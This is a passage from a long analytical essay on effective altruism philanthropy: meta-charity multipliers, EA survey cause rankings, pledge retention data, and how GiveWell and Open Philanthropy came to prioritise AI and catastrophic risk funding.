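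|---|---|---|
| 0% | impossible | $0 |
| 7% | 14 | $0.56 |
| 19% | 5.3 | $1.52 |
| 34% | 2.9 | $2.72 |
| 54% | 1.9 | $4.32 |

The 34 percent figure represents about nine people in a sample of 26. Even if the sample was random, it is so small that the 95 percent confidence interval for all members runs from roughly 19 to 54 percent, so the table includes rows for both ends. A multiplier of 8 would be enough anywhere in that range.

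The 7 percent row is more worrying for such a donor. The survey counted members, but the formula uses a share of dollars. The 26 members pledged about $26 million in total. If the nine who favoured existential risk were students expecting modest salaries, and each pledged $200,000, their cause would receive $1.8 million, or 7 percent. If they were future bankers pledging $2 million each, it would receive 69 percent. MacAskill's summary doesn't break down the pledges by cause.

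Some of the nine may also have planned to fund existential risk before they heard of 80,000 Hours. If the organisation significantly changed the careers of a quarter of them, as it did for members generally, that would be about two people. It might have influenced the others in smaller ways, for example by persuading them to give more. But a multiplier should include only money that members would not otherwise have given to the cause.

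A donor who also cares about poverty can include it in the formula. If a dollar for poverty relief is worth *w* times as much as a dollar for existential risk, the condition becomes

*m* × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *w*) > 1.

For someone who values poverty relief at a tenth of existential risk reduction, Giving What We Can returned 80 cents in donations already made for each dollar's worth of time, and $13.80 if the pledges were fulfilled. This donor's decision would therefore depend almost entirely on how much they trusted the pledges.

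### What MacAskill's readers objected to

In the same discussion, one reader who thought existential-risk research was the most valuable use of money noted that most of what the two organisations moved went to poverty or animal welfare. If the share for existential risk was small enough, the reader argued, it would be better to give directly or start a new meta-charity for the cause. MacAskill cited the 34 percent figure in reply. He expected a dollar given to 80,000 Hours to produce significantly more than a dollar's worth of existential risk reduction, even ignoring all other benefits, and said it had certainly done so already.

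The Singularity Institute was already doing something like what the reader suggested. According to *How can I reduce existential risk from AI?*, the institute probably did more than anyone to build a movement around the risk from AI. Almost all the donations this work attracted would have gone to the right cause, so a multiplier just above 1 would have been enough. But without an estimate of that multiplier, a donor could not compare the institute with 80,000 Hours.

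The reader also worried that some of the other money might do harm. People saved from poverty eat meat, and a donor who thinks that farm animals suffer a great deal might conclude that saving lives makes the world worse. MacAskill said this had deeply troubled him for some time. He now thought that nearly all the good from saving a life came from its long-run effects, such as slightly faster technological progress, and that this good outweighed the suffering. He based this on the first half of Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*. But *Astronomical Waste* as a whole puts safety ahead of faster progress, so a donor who accepted all of it would still want the money to go to existential risk.

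If money given to other causes does harm, *w* in the formula is negative. With a multiplier of 8 and 34 percent of the money going to existential risk, the meta-charity would still be worth funding unless each dollar given to other causes did at least about a third as much harm as a dollar given to existential risk did good.

Another reader doubted that people would keep earning to give, writing that it was no surprise some were doing it in 2012, but it would be surprising if most still were five years later. MacAskill's figures already allowed for members dropping out, but Giving What We Can was less than three years old when he made the estimate, so he had no record of what its members did over decades.

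Some experimental evidence supported pledges. Muehlhauser's 2011 essay describes a study in which researchers asked regular donors to increase their monthly gifts, either immediately or in two months. A year later, the increase was 32 percent higher among donors given the two-month delay, and they were no more likely to have cancelled. But a promise to give more in two months is much easier to keep than one covering a whole career.

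MacAskill himself raised the objection that future donations may be worth less than present ones. If the $130 arrives evenly over forty years, it is worth about $56 today at an annual discount rate of 5 percent, and about $16 at 20 percent. Neither figure would deter a donor to poverty relief. Someone who expected dangerous AI within ten years would have more reason to object, since only $32.50 would arrive by then.

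MacAskill also acknowledged that meta-charity was a new idea, and that most compelling arguments for new and optimistic conclusions have turned out to be false. He asked why, if meta-charity was so good, so few meta-charities existed. One reply was that people give partly to look generous, and that neither paying for recruitment nor going into finance in order to donate looks generous. If so, meta-charity could be unpopular and still work. Other readers noted that anyone who thinks they have found an exceptional opportunity has to believe that the big donors have missed it, and that every intermediary adds costs. MacAskill promised further assessments, probably every year, and offered to send people his calculations.

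Those calculations relied on members' guesses about themselves. Giving What We Can's membership form asked people how much they had expected to donate before they heard of the organisation. One new member wrote that he had answered about 2 percent of his income, based on his past behaviour, but now thought this was wrong. Errors like this could have made the estimate too high or too low.

### Whether to build the movement first

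In *So you want to save the world*, Muehlhauser asked whether researchers would make more progress over ten years by starting at once, or by spending seven years raising funds and improving people's reasoning and then hiring more and better researchers. He did not answer. To fund as much research in the last three years as a constant budget would fund in ten, the annual budget would have to be 3.3 times as large, which requires growth of about 19 percent a year for seven years. A small organisation can grow that fast, but the calculation assumes that research doesn't build on earlier research and that nothing goes badly wrong in the first seven years.

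Muehlhauser had also noticed that people around the Singularity Institute who put off direct work tended never to do it. He warned that someone who contributed only to meta-work for a while might well never do anything else. He advised such people to send a small amount, perhaps $15 a month, to strategy or direct work. This broke the usual rule that small donors should give everything to one charity, and he conceded that a perfectly rational agent might not need to. When a reader suggested that a to-do list would be cheaper, he explained that the problem was habit, not forgetting.

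MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, spent 2013 mainly on mathematical research, even though Muehlhauser thought movement-building and learning mattered most. He argued that the mathematics served both purposes because it attracted exceptionally able people, some of whom then became interested in strategy. Without a research programme, he said, many of the best people had nothing to work on and lost interest. A commenter asked whether he had noticed the warning sign of finding new reasons for something he had already decided to do. Muehlhauser said he had, but that the reasons were similar to the ones that had first changed his mind.

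Donors could also wait before giving. Like Karnofsky, the commenter who had visited England favoured a donor-advised fund, but wanted a large one dedicated to existential risk, with published standards for new projects to meet. Giving What We Can already had a trust in Britain for setting money aside, but nobody had yet written standards for a fund of this kind. Muehlhauser thought speeding up research was more important than building a reserve.

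### The undecided donors of 2012

In a comment on Muehlhauser's November 2012 guide, a secondary-school student described being unable to choose between health charities and existential risk. The student gave selfish reasons as well as good ones. Health charities had a known cost per life saved and would be less embarrassing at dinner parties. Existential risk had far higher stakes and felt like an epic adventure, but the student would have no way of telling whether a donation had helped. The student planned to earn a decent salary and donate either way. Someone suggested a call with 80,000 Hours.

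The eight people at the online meetup that October were also unsure. Raymond Arnold said that a 1 percent chance of an organisation doing something meaningful would be good enough, but asked how anyone could be sure of even that. According to *Notes from Online Optimal Philanthropy Meetup*, he wanted figures for existential risk, and a summary that people without a computer science degree could use to make an informed decision. He found it intuitively plausible that a donation to reduce existential risk would do more good than one to the Against Malaria Foundation, but he thought the whole point of GiveWell was that intuition isn't always reliable.

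The others disagreed about whether donors could predict long-term effects. Beckstead thought bed nets had ripple effects, because they help an economy grow and growth compounds. Scott Dickey, who gave away a quarter of his income, called such effects "static". He thought predictions tended to fail after about a month, and that donors should stick to what they could predict. Kaufman treated the good and bad long-term consequences of bed nets as cancelling out. Donors who think this way have little reason to switch to existential risk, however large the movement becomes, unless someone shows them that work on it has predictable results.

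The group had also tried recruiting, with mixed success. Kaufman's university friends, especially the programmers and engineers, found the idea sensible, and some earned more than they knew what to do with. Dickey's colleagues called him "cold", and their workplace appeal used a picture of a crying puppy. He approved of GiveWell's focus on wealthy people, but about ten conversations with his own father produced a single $100 gift. Arnold brought up the subject over Christmas dinner and described it as the "worst idea ever". His grandmother, the relative most likely to donate, preferred to support her own community.

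Kaufman pointed out that a recruit had to accept two ideas, giving a lot and giving effectively, and that persuading one person to give $10,000 a year was a real achievement. It would take fifty such recruits, all giving to the Singularity Institute, to cover its 2011 spending. He also noted that few people in the movement were in their late thirties or older, so most members had yet to reach their highest-earning years.

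80,000 Hours had made little impression on this group, though it might have been expected to draw such people towards existential risk. Dickey had stopped reading its blog because he already knew about maximising income and thought it left the choice of charities to GiveWell. Kaufman had found mostly summaries of ideas he already knew. He was content with what he was doing, and warned the others not to become attached to plans that were worthwhile only if their impact was "too huge to think about".

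## Whether members moved their giving to existential risk

Effective altruists now rate AI risk about as highly as global poverty, which was clearly their top cause in 2015. Their donations seem to have shifted much less. Nearly 60 percent of the money that Giving What We Can's donors recorded between 2020 and 2022 went to improving human wellbeing, and just over 10 percent went to "creating a better future", the category that covers existential risk.

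### What members say matters most

The Effective Altruism Survey is a recurring, voluntary questionnaire for people in the movement. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, by Pedersen and Moss, analyses about 1,850 responses to the latest edition. Respondents rated how much of the movement's resources each cause should receive, from none to "top priority". They could give several causes the highest rating, so the percentages below are not votes for a single favourite.

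| Cause | Top priority | Top or near-top priority |
|---|---|---|
| AI risks | 35% | about 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | about 70% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | about 55% |
| Biosecurity | 15% | 62% |
| Mental health | 5% | 19% |

Support for work on AI risks and animal welfare has risen steadily since the survey first listed them. Support for biosecurity has slipped since 2022, while support for nuclear security, the remaining existential risks, climate change and mental health rose until 2020 and then fell. Among existential risks, therefore, only AI has had a long rise in support.

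Pedersen and Moss also asked people to divide the movement's resources by percentage. On average, respondents allocated about 37 percent to causes that help people in the near term, 35 percent to longtermist causes (including global catastrophic risks) and 24 percent to animals. Those who considered themselves highly engaged gave longtermist causes 38.9 percent and near-term human causes 29.6 percent. Less engaged respondents favored near-term human causes, giving them 45.8 percent and longtermist causes 29.7 percent.

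A reader asked why AI should count as longtermist when many effective altruists expect the danger within ten years. The survey team replied that people who rated AI highly gave almost twice as large a share to the longtermist category and also tended to agree that the very long-term future matters most. But respondents as a whole were neutral about that statement, with many on each side, and agreement fell slightly between 2022 and 2024 while AI's rating rose. Some of the recent support for AI work probably comes from people who worry about danger in their own lifetimes and have not accepted Bostrom's argument about future generations.

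### Whether people changed their minds

MacAskill had expected that people who joined to help the poor would later move to existential risk. The survey averages for existential risk would rise if that happened, but also if new members arrived already worried about AI or if members who cared about poverty left. Comparing one year's respondents with another's cannot separate these explanations.

Pedersen and Moss tested whether age, gender, ethnicity, student status, year of joining and engagement predicted how people divided the resources, and only engagement made a substantial difference. Once the analysis allowed for engagement, those who joined early did not give existential risk a noticeably larger share than newcomers did. There should have been such a gap if members drifted towards existential risk simply by staying in the movement, so its absence weakens MacAskill's expectation. It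 does not refute it, because staying might make people more engaged and engagement might then change their minds. The link could also run the other way, with people who already care about AI finding more in the movement to engage with.

An earlier edition, Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, warned against inferring too strong a link between involvement and choice of cause. The questions measured people's priorities imperfectly, and the survey may have missed some influences on those priorities.

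The 2022 *EA Survey* asked respondents whether they would have got involved if the community had done little about the causes that interested them most at the time. 57.2 percent thought they at least probably would have, while 31.5 percent thought it more likely that they would not. Most respondents also said that the movement's general principles had mattered more to them than its particular causes. These answers give some support for recruiting people first and discussing causes afterwards. But nearly a third of respondents may have used the movement mainly to pursue an interest they already had, and recruiters cannot take full credit for those people's later donations to that cause.

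### Where the money went

The percentages in the 2024 survey describe what respondents think the whole movement should do, and people can hold such views without donating anything. The survey used to ask which charities people gave to. In a discussion titled *Most recent EA giving prioritization survey*, Moss explained that the team stopped asking in 2020 to shorten the questionnaire so that more people would finish it. Giving What We Can has better evidence for later years, because its members record their gifts and many donors give through its website.

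Giving What We Can's pledge covered only poverty until late 2014, when the organisation opened it to any cause. Members who came to favour existential risk reduction could then fund it without breaking their pledge. The organisation now describes its goal as a world "without preventable suffering or existential risk", and it recommends charities working on global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks without ranking these areas.

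Giving What We Can examined donations made from 2020 to 2022 and found that about a fifth of the money went to several causes at once or to causes it could not identify. Slightly less than a tenth went to animal welfare. If the unclassified fifth was divided like the rest, existential risk and related work received about an eighth of the total. Even if that entire fifth went to existential risk and related work, their share would be about 30 percent, below the 34 percent of members in 80,000 Hours' small 2012 sample who planned to support existential risk.

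The gap between 35 percent in the survey and 10 percent in the records is hard to interpret because the figures describe different groups in different years, and Giving What We Can had spent its early years recruiting people who cared about poverty. People who think AI is the greatest danger may also be more inclined to work on it than to donate. Others may favour existential risk for the movement as a whole but give their own money elsewhere because they expect large foundations to fund it.

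Fewer than 1 percent of the donors, dozens of people, gave half the recorded money, and hundreds more gave most of the rest. The share of donors who support existential risk reduction could therefore be well above or below the tenth of the money that went to it.

By 2025, Giving What We Can's roughly 20,000 donors and pledgers were recording more than $80 million in donations a year. If a tenth of that still goes to existential risk, that is about $8 million a year, sixteen times what the Singularity Institute was spending in early 2011. AI's growing popularity since 2022 might have raised the figure. But donors would have given much of this money to charity without any pledge.

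### How long pledgers kept giving

In 2012, one of MacAskill's readers doubted that people would keep earning to give. Giving 10 percent of an ordinary salary is an easier promise to keep than staying in a lucrative job for charity's sake. Even so, Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, found that 59 percent of pledgers recorded a donation in the first year after pledging and only about 30 percent did so after five years.

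Whitfield fitted a curve to the records of people who pledged between 2013 and 2023. If *t* is the number of years since the pledge, the proportion still recording donations is

*P*(*t*) = 27.8% + (59.4% − 27.8%) × 0.52*ᵗ*.

The curve falls toward a permanent floor of 27.8 percent, and the remaining gap shrinks by nearly half each year. The curve gives 44 percent after one year, 36 percent after two and 29 percent after five. It then hardly changes for the rest of a 35-year pledge, although the data covered only about ten years.

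Members do not have to report their gifts, so some who have recorded nothing may still be donating. Whitfield raised the recorded total by 14 percent to allow for unreported donations. But when Giving What We Can surveyed people who had recorded nothing, it found no meaningful sign that most were giving. The sample was very small, and Whitfield had little confidence in the result.

People who keep recording donations give about $8,500 a year. The model predicts that an average pledger will record about $88,000 before retirement, or roughly $100,000 including unreported gifts. A nominal 35-year pledge is worth about ten years of giving at the $8,500 rate. Forecasts based on the average pledge of $1 million in 80,000 Hours' 2012 sample were therefore probably far too high, though people in that sample may have had very different career plans from the pledgers in the model.

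Among the earliest members, who pledged between 2009 and 2012, the average gift from those still recording donations grew over the years, with large fluctuations. Whitfield left this group out of the model because recent members had not followed the same pattern. The evaluation for 2020 to 2022 had included the early group and concluded that the average pledger's giving rose with time, because increases from those who stayed more than made up for those who left. This had surprised Giving What We Can, whose 2015 evaluation had assumed that giving would fall by 5 percent a year. Critics had thought even that assumption optimistic, given data from the Effective Altruism Survey.

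Jeff Kaufman, who took part in the 2012 meetup, reviewed the figures for 2020 to 2022 and doubted that members ever stopped dropping out. He plotted each year's recruits separately and calculated that, from about the fifth year on, the proportion recording donations still fell by an average of 2 percent a year. He thought this was probably too optimistic for recent recruits. A member of the evaluation team agreed that the proportion did not clearly stop falling at 30 percent.

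Whitfield's later model still included a floor, and about 94 percent of a pledger's predicted giving depends on it. If the floor fell by 2 percent a year, recorded giving over a lifetime would be about $65,000 instead of $88,000. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*, published in 2026, reports that members are dropping out faster than Whitfield estimated. But those who remain give more over time, and the estimate of $100,000 per pledger has stayed about the same.

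### How much of the giving the pledge caused

Only part of the $100,000 counts as Giving What We Can's achievement. Whitfield first discounted future gifts by 3.5 percent a year, which reduced the total to about $61,000. About 77 percent of pledged money went to charities the team considered highly effective, leaving $47,000. The team then estimated that a third of this, or about $15,000 per pledge, would not have been given without Giving What We Can.

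The last step is the least certain, because it depends on donors' guesses about what they would otherwise have done. Among those who answered one survey, people giving around $3,200 a year attributed 68 percent of their giving to Giving What We Can's influence, while people giving around $120,000 attributed 41 percent. Whitfield lowered these figures to allow for those who had not replied, but acknowledged that it is difficult for donors to imagine what they would have given without the organisation. It had no comparison group of similar people who had never encountered the pledge. Grateful members may overstate its influence, and members who would have become generous anyway cannot reliably know that.

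To calculate the multiplier for 2023 and 2024, Whitfield valued pledges in two ways. One method added up the future donations expected from new members, which came to $21.6 million. The other counted what existing members had given during the two years because of the organisation, which came to $19.3 million. Whitfield took the average, $20.4 million, added $7 million from other donors who used the website, and subtracted $3.9 million for what the staff might have contributed in other jobs. This left $23.5 million, or about $6 for each dollar of the $3.9 million the organisation had spent.

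The previous evaluation had put the multiplier at 30. Since then, new pledges had fallen from about 1,200 a year to 700, while annual costs had risen to roughly two and a half times their earlier level, partly because the organisation was separating from its parent. Whitfield also used stricter methods, some of which would lower the earlier estimate too. New pledges later recovered from about 600 in 2023 to 900 in 2024, then grew another 24 percent in 2025, when the multiplier rose to 7.

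### The return for existential risk

The table applies the break-even test to the published multipliers, for a donor who cares only about existential risk. The first share is the approximate one from 2020 to 2022, and the second also counts all the unidentified money as going to existential risk. The last row comes from *GWWC's giving multiplier*, a very uncertain outside forecast of what additional funding would achieve in 2025.

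| Estimate | Multiplier | Existential-risk dollars per $1, at a 10% share | At a 30% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2022, best guess | 30 | $3.00 | $9.00 |
| 2020–2022, conservative | 9 | $0.90 | $2.70 |
| 2023–2024, best guess | 6 | $0.60 | $1.80 |
| 2023–2024, conservative | 0.9 | $0.09 | $0.27 |
| 2025, best guess | 7 | $0.70 | $2.10 |
| 2025, outside forecast | 13 | $1.30 | $3.90 |

On the best guess for 2020 to 2022, such a donor would have done about three times as much for existential risk by funding Giving What We Can as by giving to the cause directly. The organisation's own estimates for the following years suggest that a direct gift would have done more if the share had stayed at 10 percent. In 2025, the share would have had to reach about 14 percent for the two options to do equal good. It may well have, given how many members now favour AI work.

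The result also changes quickly for a donor who sees some value in the other causes. At a multiplier of 6 and a 10 percent share, funding Giving What We Can breaks even if a dollar for health or animals is worth about 7 percent as much as a dollar for existential risk. Few people in the movement would value it lower than that. But at the conservative multiplier of 0.9, funding the organisation does not break even however much the donor values the other causes, because it moves less money than it spends. Whitfield considered this multiplier very unlikely because it requires every pessimistic assumption to be true at once.

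All these calculations assume that Giving What We Can influenced donors to existential risk as much as it influenced other donors. *My impact assessment of Giving What We Can*, an outside analysis, recommends studying how much of the money for "creating a better future" donors would have given anyway, because its author suspects that this category accounts for most of the good the donations do. If people who fund AI safety mostly learn about it elsewhere, the true return could be far below the table's figures. It could also be higher, because the multiplier doesn't count the good members do by changing careers or persuading others to donate.

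Most of the multipliers are also averages over past spending, and Giving What We Can expects diminishing returns as it grows. Its long-term target is a million pledgers who together give $3 billion a year. If a tenth of that went to existential risk, the field would receive $300 million a year, but the organisation added only about 1,100 pledgers in 2025.

A single wealthy donor can give more than hundreds of ordinary members combined. Whitfield's breakdown of donations by cause for 2023 and 2024 excludes some of the largest donors, one of whom gave $10 million to a climate fund. That gift was larger than the $7 million that Whitfield credited to Giving What We Can's influence on everyone who gave through its website without a pledge. Whitfield found no evidence that the organisation had affected pledgers who gave more than $1 million a year, though by 2026 several donors at that level had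 told the organisation that it had influenced how much they gave.

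## How GiveWell's research led its largest donors to fund existential risk

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna came to GiveWell around 2011 and began by paying for mosquito nets. Five years later, the research project that GiveWell ran with them made reducing the risks from advanced AI a major priority. GiveWell first called the project GiveWell Labs, then renamed it the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014. It separated from GiveWell in 2017 and took its present name, Coefficient Giving, in November 2025.

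### GiveWell Labs

GiveWell started GiveWell Labs in September 2011 because its usual method excluded too many giving opportunities. It had chosen its fields in advance and turned away charities outside them. It also couldn't tell a charity how much money a recommendation would bring, so it recommended only charities that could use almost any amount well. GiveWell set aside about a quarter of its research time for Labs, which could consider projects of any kind in any field (Karnofsky 2011, *Announcing GiveWell Labs*). Donors had already committed at least $1 million to whatever the new team chose.

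Four days later, in *Why GiveWell Labs?* (2011), he explained that the choice of field might matter more than any other decision a donor makes, so it was dangerous to guess at one and stick with it. The best field could also change. He suspected that research on diseases of poor countries had been an excellent choice until the Gates Foundation began trying to fund the best of it.

Karnofsky's other reason was that most of the money GiveWell influenced came from large donors. GiveWell had more followers giving $100 than giving $10,000, but far fewer than a hundred times as many, so the $10,000 donors gave more in total. People who gave over $1 million a year generally wanted to fund whole projects, and GiveWell had none to offer them. Karnofsky did not mention existential risk in either post, but GiveWell could now recommend it to donors rich enough to fund whole projects.

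### Moskovitz and Tuna

Moskovitz had left Facebook in 2008 and was running the software company Asana. Tuna was a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*. In December 2010 they became the youngest couple to sign the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth, according to *Cari Tuna*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum. Tuna took charge of working out where the money should go. People advised her to consider the couple's passions, but she told the Chronicle of Philanthropy, in *Wringing the Most Good Out of a Facebook Fortune*, that this was "not exactly the approach" she had in mind.

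Tuna learned of GiveWell from *The Life You Can Save*, Peter Singer's book about the duty to help the world's poor, and met Karnofsky through a mutual friend at about the same time. She joined GiveWell's board in April 2011. That December, she announced in *Guest post from Cari Tuna* that Good Ventures, the couple's new foundation, would give $750,000 to GiveWell's two top charities, with two thirds going to the Against Malaria Foundation and the rest to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative. She hoped the foundation's work would help bring about lasting reductions in poverty.

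GiveWell and Good Ventures became partners in 2012. Karnofsky (2012) wrote in *GiveWell and Good Ventures* that they would "act as a single team" wherever their interests overlapped, with one list of priorities and one process for judging requests. Each kept control of its own money. He thought the arrangement was unusual and admitted that this might be because it was a bad idea.

Some people had hoped that as the movement grew, charity evaluators would steer wealthy donors towards existential risk, and this partnership made that possible. The couple had promised to give away most of their fortune before they started working with GiveWell, so the movement can't take credit for all of it. But few foundations were funding work on extinction at the time, so without GiveWell the couple's money would probably have gone to other causes.

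### What the advisers said

In 2013 an unnamed philanthropist asked Nick Beckstead and Carl Shulman what they would do with unlimited money. They answered that they would examine many causes systematically and look for the best long-run outcomes for humanity. They would start with immigration reform, better forecasting, research integrity, global catastrophic risks and "philanthropic infrastructure", which included GiveWell. They estimated that only about 0.1 percent of foundation spending went to catastrophic risks other than climate change.

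Tuna replied that this sounded a lot like what GiveWell and Good Ventures were already doing, and that GiveWell Labs was looking into four of the five causes. She added that both organisations cared deeply about the long-term course of civilisation. Two years earlier, she had written publicly only about helping people in need.

Shulman thought Good Ventures could learn faster by spending money directly on information, for example by commissioning opinion polls, paying laboratories to repeat important studies, or hiring consultants to gather data. He argued that $5 million spent this way would teach it much more than raising the Against Malaria Foundation's funding from $15 million to $20 million.

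GiveWell interviewed Shulman that September and Seth Baum a week later. Shulman told GiveWell that many effective altruists prioritized the future but did no direct work on it, perhaps because nobody they trusted had recommended anything. He expected many of them to contribute if GiveWell did. He also said lobbying had worked so well for asteroids because governments only had to spend more on known methods, and because a bad asteroid policy doesn't make an impact more likely.

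Baum was less encouraging about measuring the risks. In GiveWell's *A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013* (2013), he said he knew of no credible estimate of the total chance of a global catastrophe in the next decade or two. He and two colleagues had built a detailed model of the risk of nuclear war between the United States and Russia, but their estimates for a single year still varied by several orders of magnitude. He suggested precautions that would help in many disasters, such as larger grain stores and bunkers. He thought governments would accept these precautions more easily if the precautions also helped with hurricanes and droughts.

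Most of the evidence for the brief investigation of February 2014 came from the interviews. Open Philanthropy described its research as "rather cursory" and said it did not know how additional money would reduce risk, which was what a donor comparing catastrophic risks with bed nets most needed to know.

### Why Karnofsky preferred a broader category

Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky spent much of their January 2014 meeting with Karnofsky trying to understand why he talked about global catastrophic risks instead of existential risks. According to the transcript, *01-16-2014 conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky* (2014), he drew a curve representing living standards and human control over the environment, which stayed flat for most of history and then rose sharply. He said nobody really knew what had caused the rise, so nobody could be sure it would resume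 after a severe disruption. Even a disaster that left many people alive might therefore destroy humanity's future.

Yudkowsky objected that an event with a 90 percent chance of permanently limiting the future is ninety times worse than one with a 1 percent chance. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic but doubted that anyone could estimate such chances well enough to use it. He drew pie charts for bioterrorism and climate change, each with a thin slice for extinction and a large one for other catastrophes. Yudkowsky agreed with both charts, but he was mainly worried about an event unlike anything already happening, such as an AI that improved itself.

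Karnofsky also complained that people told him Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* had proved that existential risk mattered most, although the essay doesn't address whether others are already dealing with the problem. Yudkowsky said he agreed. He also asked how much money Karnofsky would need to control before he tried to do something about bioterrorism, nanotechnology or AI. According to MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), the answer was "less than Good Ventures has".

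The broader category let Karnofsky's team consider disasters that are unlikely to kill everybody, such as solar storms that damage power grids, and support work that also protects people alive today. A donor who gave little weight to future generations could back much of the programme. But someone who cares mainly about extinction would expect some of the money to go to work that does little to prevent it.

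### The test for causes

Open Philanthropy chose causes by three criteria:

- **Importance** is how much harm a problem does, or is likely to do.
- **Neglectedness** is how little other people are doing about it. (Staff first called this "crowdedness", and wanted little of it.)
- **Tractability** is how much difference additional work can make.

*Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (Berger 2014) applied the test to catastrophic risks. Alexander Berger, then a GiveWell researcher, thought these risks did well on the first two criteria and badly on the third. Future generations would get much of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe, but they can't vote or lobby. Everyone alive would share the rest, so no particular group has much reason to campaign for prevention. A foundation can take a longer view than a politician, but it would struggle to know whether it was making any difference,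 because these disasters almost never happen.

Berger first ranked natural risks below those that people create. Humans have existed for several hundred thousand years. If they had faced a 10 percent chance of extinction every 10,000 years, their chance of surviving thirty such periods would have been 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent, so the natural risk is probably lower. He noted that this reasoning is open to doubt because only survivors can do the calculation. Humanity's long survival provides little evidence about the risks from nuclear weapons and biotechnology, which are only decades old.

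Asteroids show how the test works when the data are good. An impact large enough that it could cause a global catastrophe happens about once in 700,000 years, which is a 1 in 7,000 chance per century. NASA had already found 93 percent of the near-Earth asteroids of that size, and none was on course to hit Earth. The undiscovered 7 percent pose a risk of roughly 1 in 100,000 for the century.

For biosecurity, which covers pandemics, biological weapons and dangerous research, Berger had to rely more on judgement. He rated its importance highly because natural pandemics were already a credible threat and engineered diseases might become a worse one. Although the United States government spent about $5 billion on biosecurity in 2012, he knew of only one American foundation working on it, at a low level, and thought a private donor might influence how the government spent its money. Many of the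 people he consulted said that preparations were poor and that a new funder could help, but he still had no clear idea which projects to fund.

| Risk | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | About 1 in 100,000 this century | Low, because NASA and a private foundation were working on it | Relatively high |
| Large volcanic eruptions | Under 1 percent this century for one that causes major crop failures | High among philanthropists | Low, since nobody can prevent an eruption |
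| Pandemics and biological weapons | High, and perhaps rising | Mixed, with much government money but little from foundations | Promising, but with no list of projects |
| Advanced AI | Possibly extreme, though most researchers were unconcerned | High | Unclear |

Berger ranked biosecurity first, research on cooling the planet artificially second and AI third, without combining the criteria in a formula. He had low confidence in the ranking. He guessed that each of the three had perhaps a 1 percent chance or more of causing extreme harm in the next fifty to a hundred years.

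The test of importance, neglectedness and tractability is stricter than the argument from future lives, because a cause can have enormous stakes and still fail on the other two criteria. However, a funder that cannot measure tractability may choose causes on importance and neglectedness alone. The existential-risk calculations that Karnofsky criticised had the same weakness.

### How Karnofsky changed his mind about AI

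Karnofsky added a note to Berger's post saying that he found AI considerably more promising than Berger did. Most AI researchers saw no urgent danger, and he took this seriously, but he guessed that they had never looked into whether anyone needed to prepare yet, rather than being confident that nobody did. He thought the stakes could justify the work even if it had a fairly low chance of helping.

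He and his colleagues began an investigation but paused it when they heard that the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit, was planning a conference on the subject in Puerto Rico. Two people attended on their behalf in January 2015. Afterwards many researchers signed an open letter saying that AI carried risks that people could usefully study now, and Elon Musk committed $10 million to such research. Open Philanthropy (2015) called the conference "a major update". It still ranked biosecurity first, partly because it did not yet know which work Musk's money would leave unfunded.

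By 2016, AI had become a higher priority. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), Karnofsky recalled assuming that experts had strong reasons not to worry about AI risk and just weren't bothering to argue with people who did. He had thought one such reason might be the distinction between tools and agents, on which he had based part of his 2012 criticism of the Singularity Institute. He changed his view as he got to know AI researchers, saw how they received Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and heard reports from the Puerto Rico conference. A longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, describes the change as fairly dramatic. He had also reconsidered his views on the effective altruism community and on how much weight to give metrics and feedback when judging an idea.

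He mostly reports a change in how he interpreted other people's silence. If the experts had no good answer to those who were worried, their lack of concern was weaker evidence of safety than he had thought. This doesn't show that the danger is large or that money can reduce it. His sources also overlapped. Berger had noticed that most people who compared catastrophic risks had connections to effective altruism, and that GiveWell had strong ties to it too. The open letter is better evidence because many of its signatories came from outside effective altruism, though it endorsed research and didn't predict catastrophe.

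Karnofsky's team used the term "transformative AI" for systems that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution (Karnofsky 2016, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). In 2016 they put the chance of such systems arriving within twenty years at 10 percent or more. AI risk now passed the test. Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* described it as having "extremely high importance, high neglectedness, and reasonable tractability". He planned to place a larger bet on AI that year than on any other cause, though not necessarily in dollars, because he wasn't sure there were large grants to make.

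The project had already added about $1.2 million to Musk's research fund in 2015. In August 2016 it made its first large AI grant, giving the University of California, Berkeley $5.5 million over five years to help the computer scientist Stuart Russell set up the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The grant came to about $1.1 million a year, the same as the whole annual budget of MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute a few years earlier. In 2017 the project granted $30 million to OpenAI.

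Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, four years after Karnofsky argued that withholding money would probably help MIRI more than donating. Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI when Karnofsky criticised it, joined Open Philanthropy and later directed its work on AI policy.

### Dividing the money between worldviews

Karnofsky kept funding other causes alongside AI, a policy he named "worldview diversification" in December 2016. A worldview here is a set of moral and factual beliefs that favours one kind of giving. For example, someone may believe that future people count as much as present ones, that only people alive now matter, or that animals' suffering matters nearly as much as humans'. A funder that diversifies gives substantial amounts to the best causes under each worldview it finds plausible.

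The idea goes back at least to the January 2014 meeting, where Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky discussed what to do when several pictures of the world might be right and far more value is at stake in one than in the others. They agreed that multiplying huge values by small probabilities was not the best method. They also considered dividing resources among the pictures in proportion to their likelihood, but found problems with every explicit rule.

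A simplified example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 20 percent chance that future people count fully. In that case, a dollar for existential risk does 1,000 units of good and a dollar for bed nets does 10. If future people don't count, the first dollar does 1 unit and the second still does 10. The expected values per dollar are then

existential risk: 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 1 = 200.8
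bed nets: 10.

A funder who maximises expected value gives all the money to existential risk reduction, while one who divides it in proportion to the probabilities gives 20 percent to existential risk reduction and achieves an average of 48 units per dollar.

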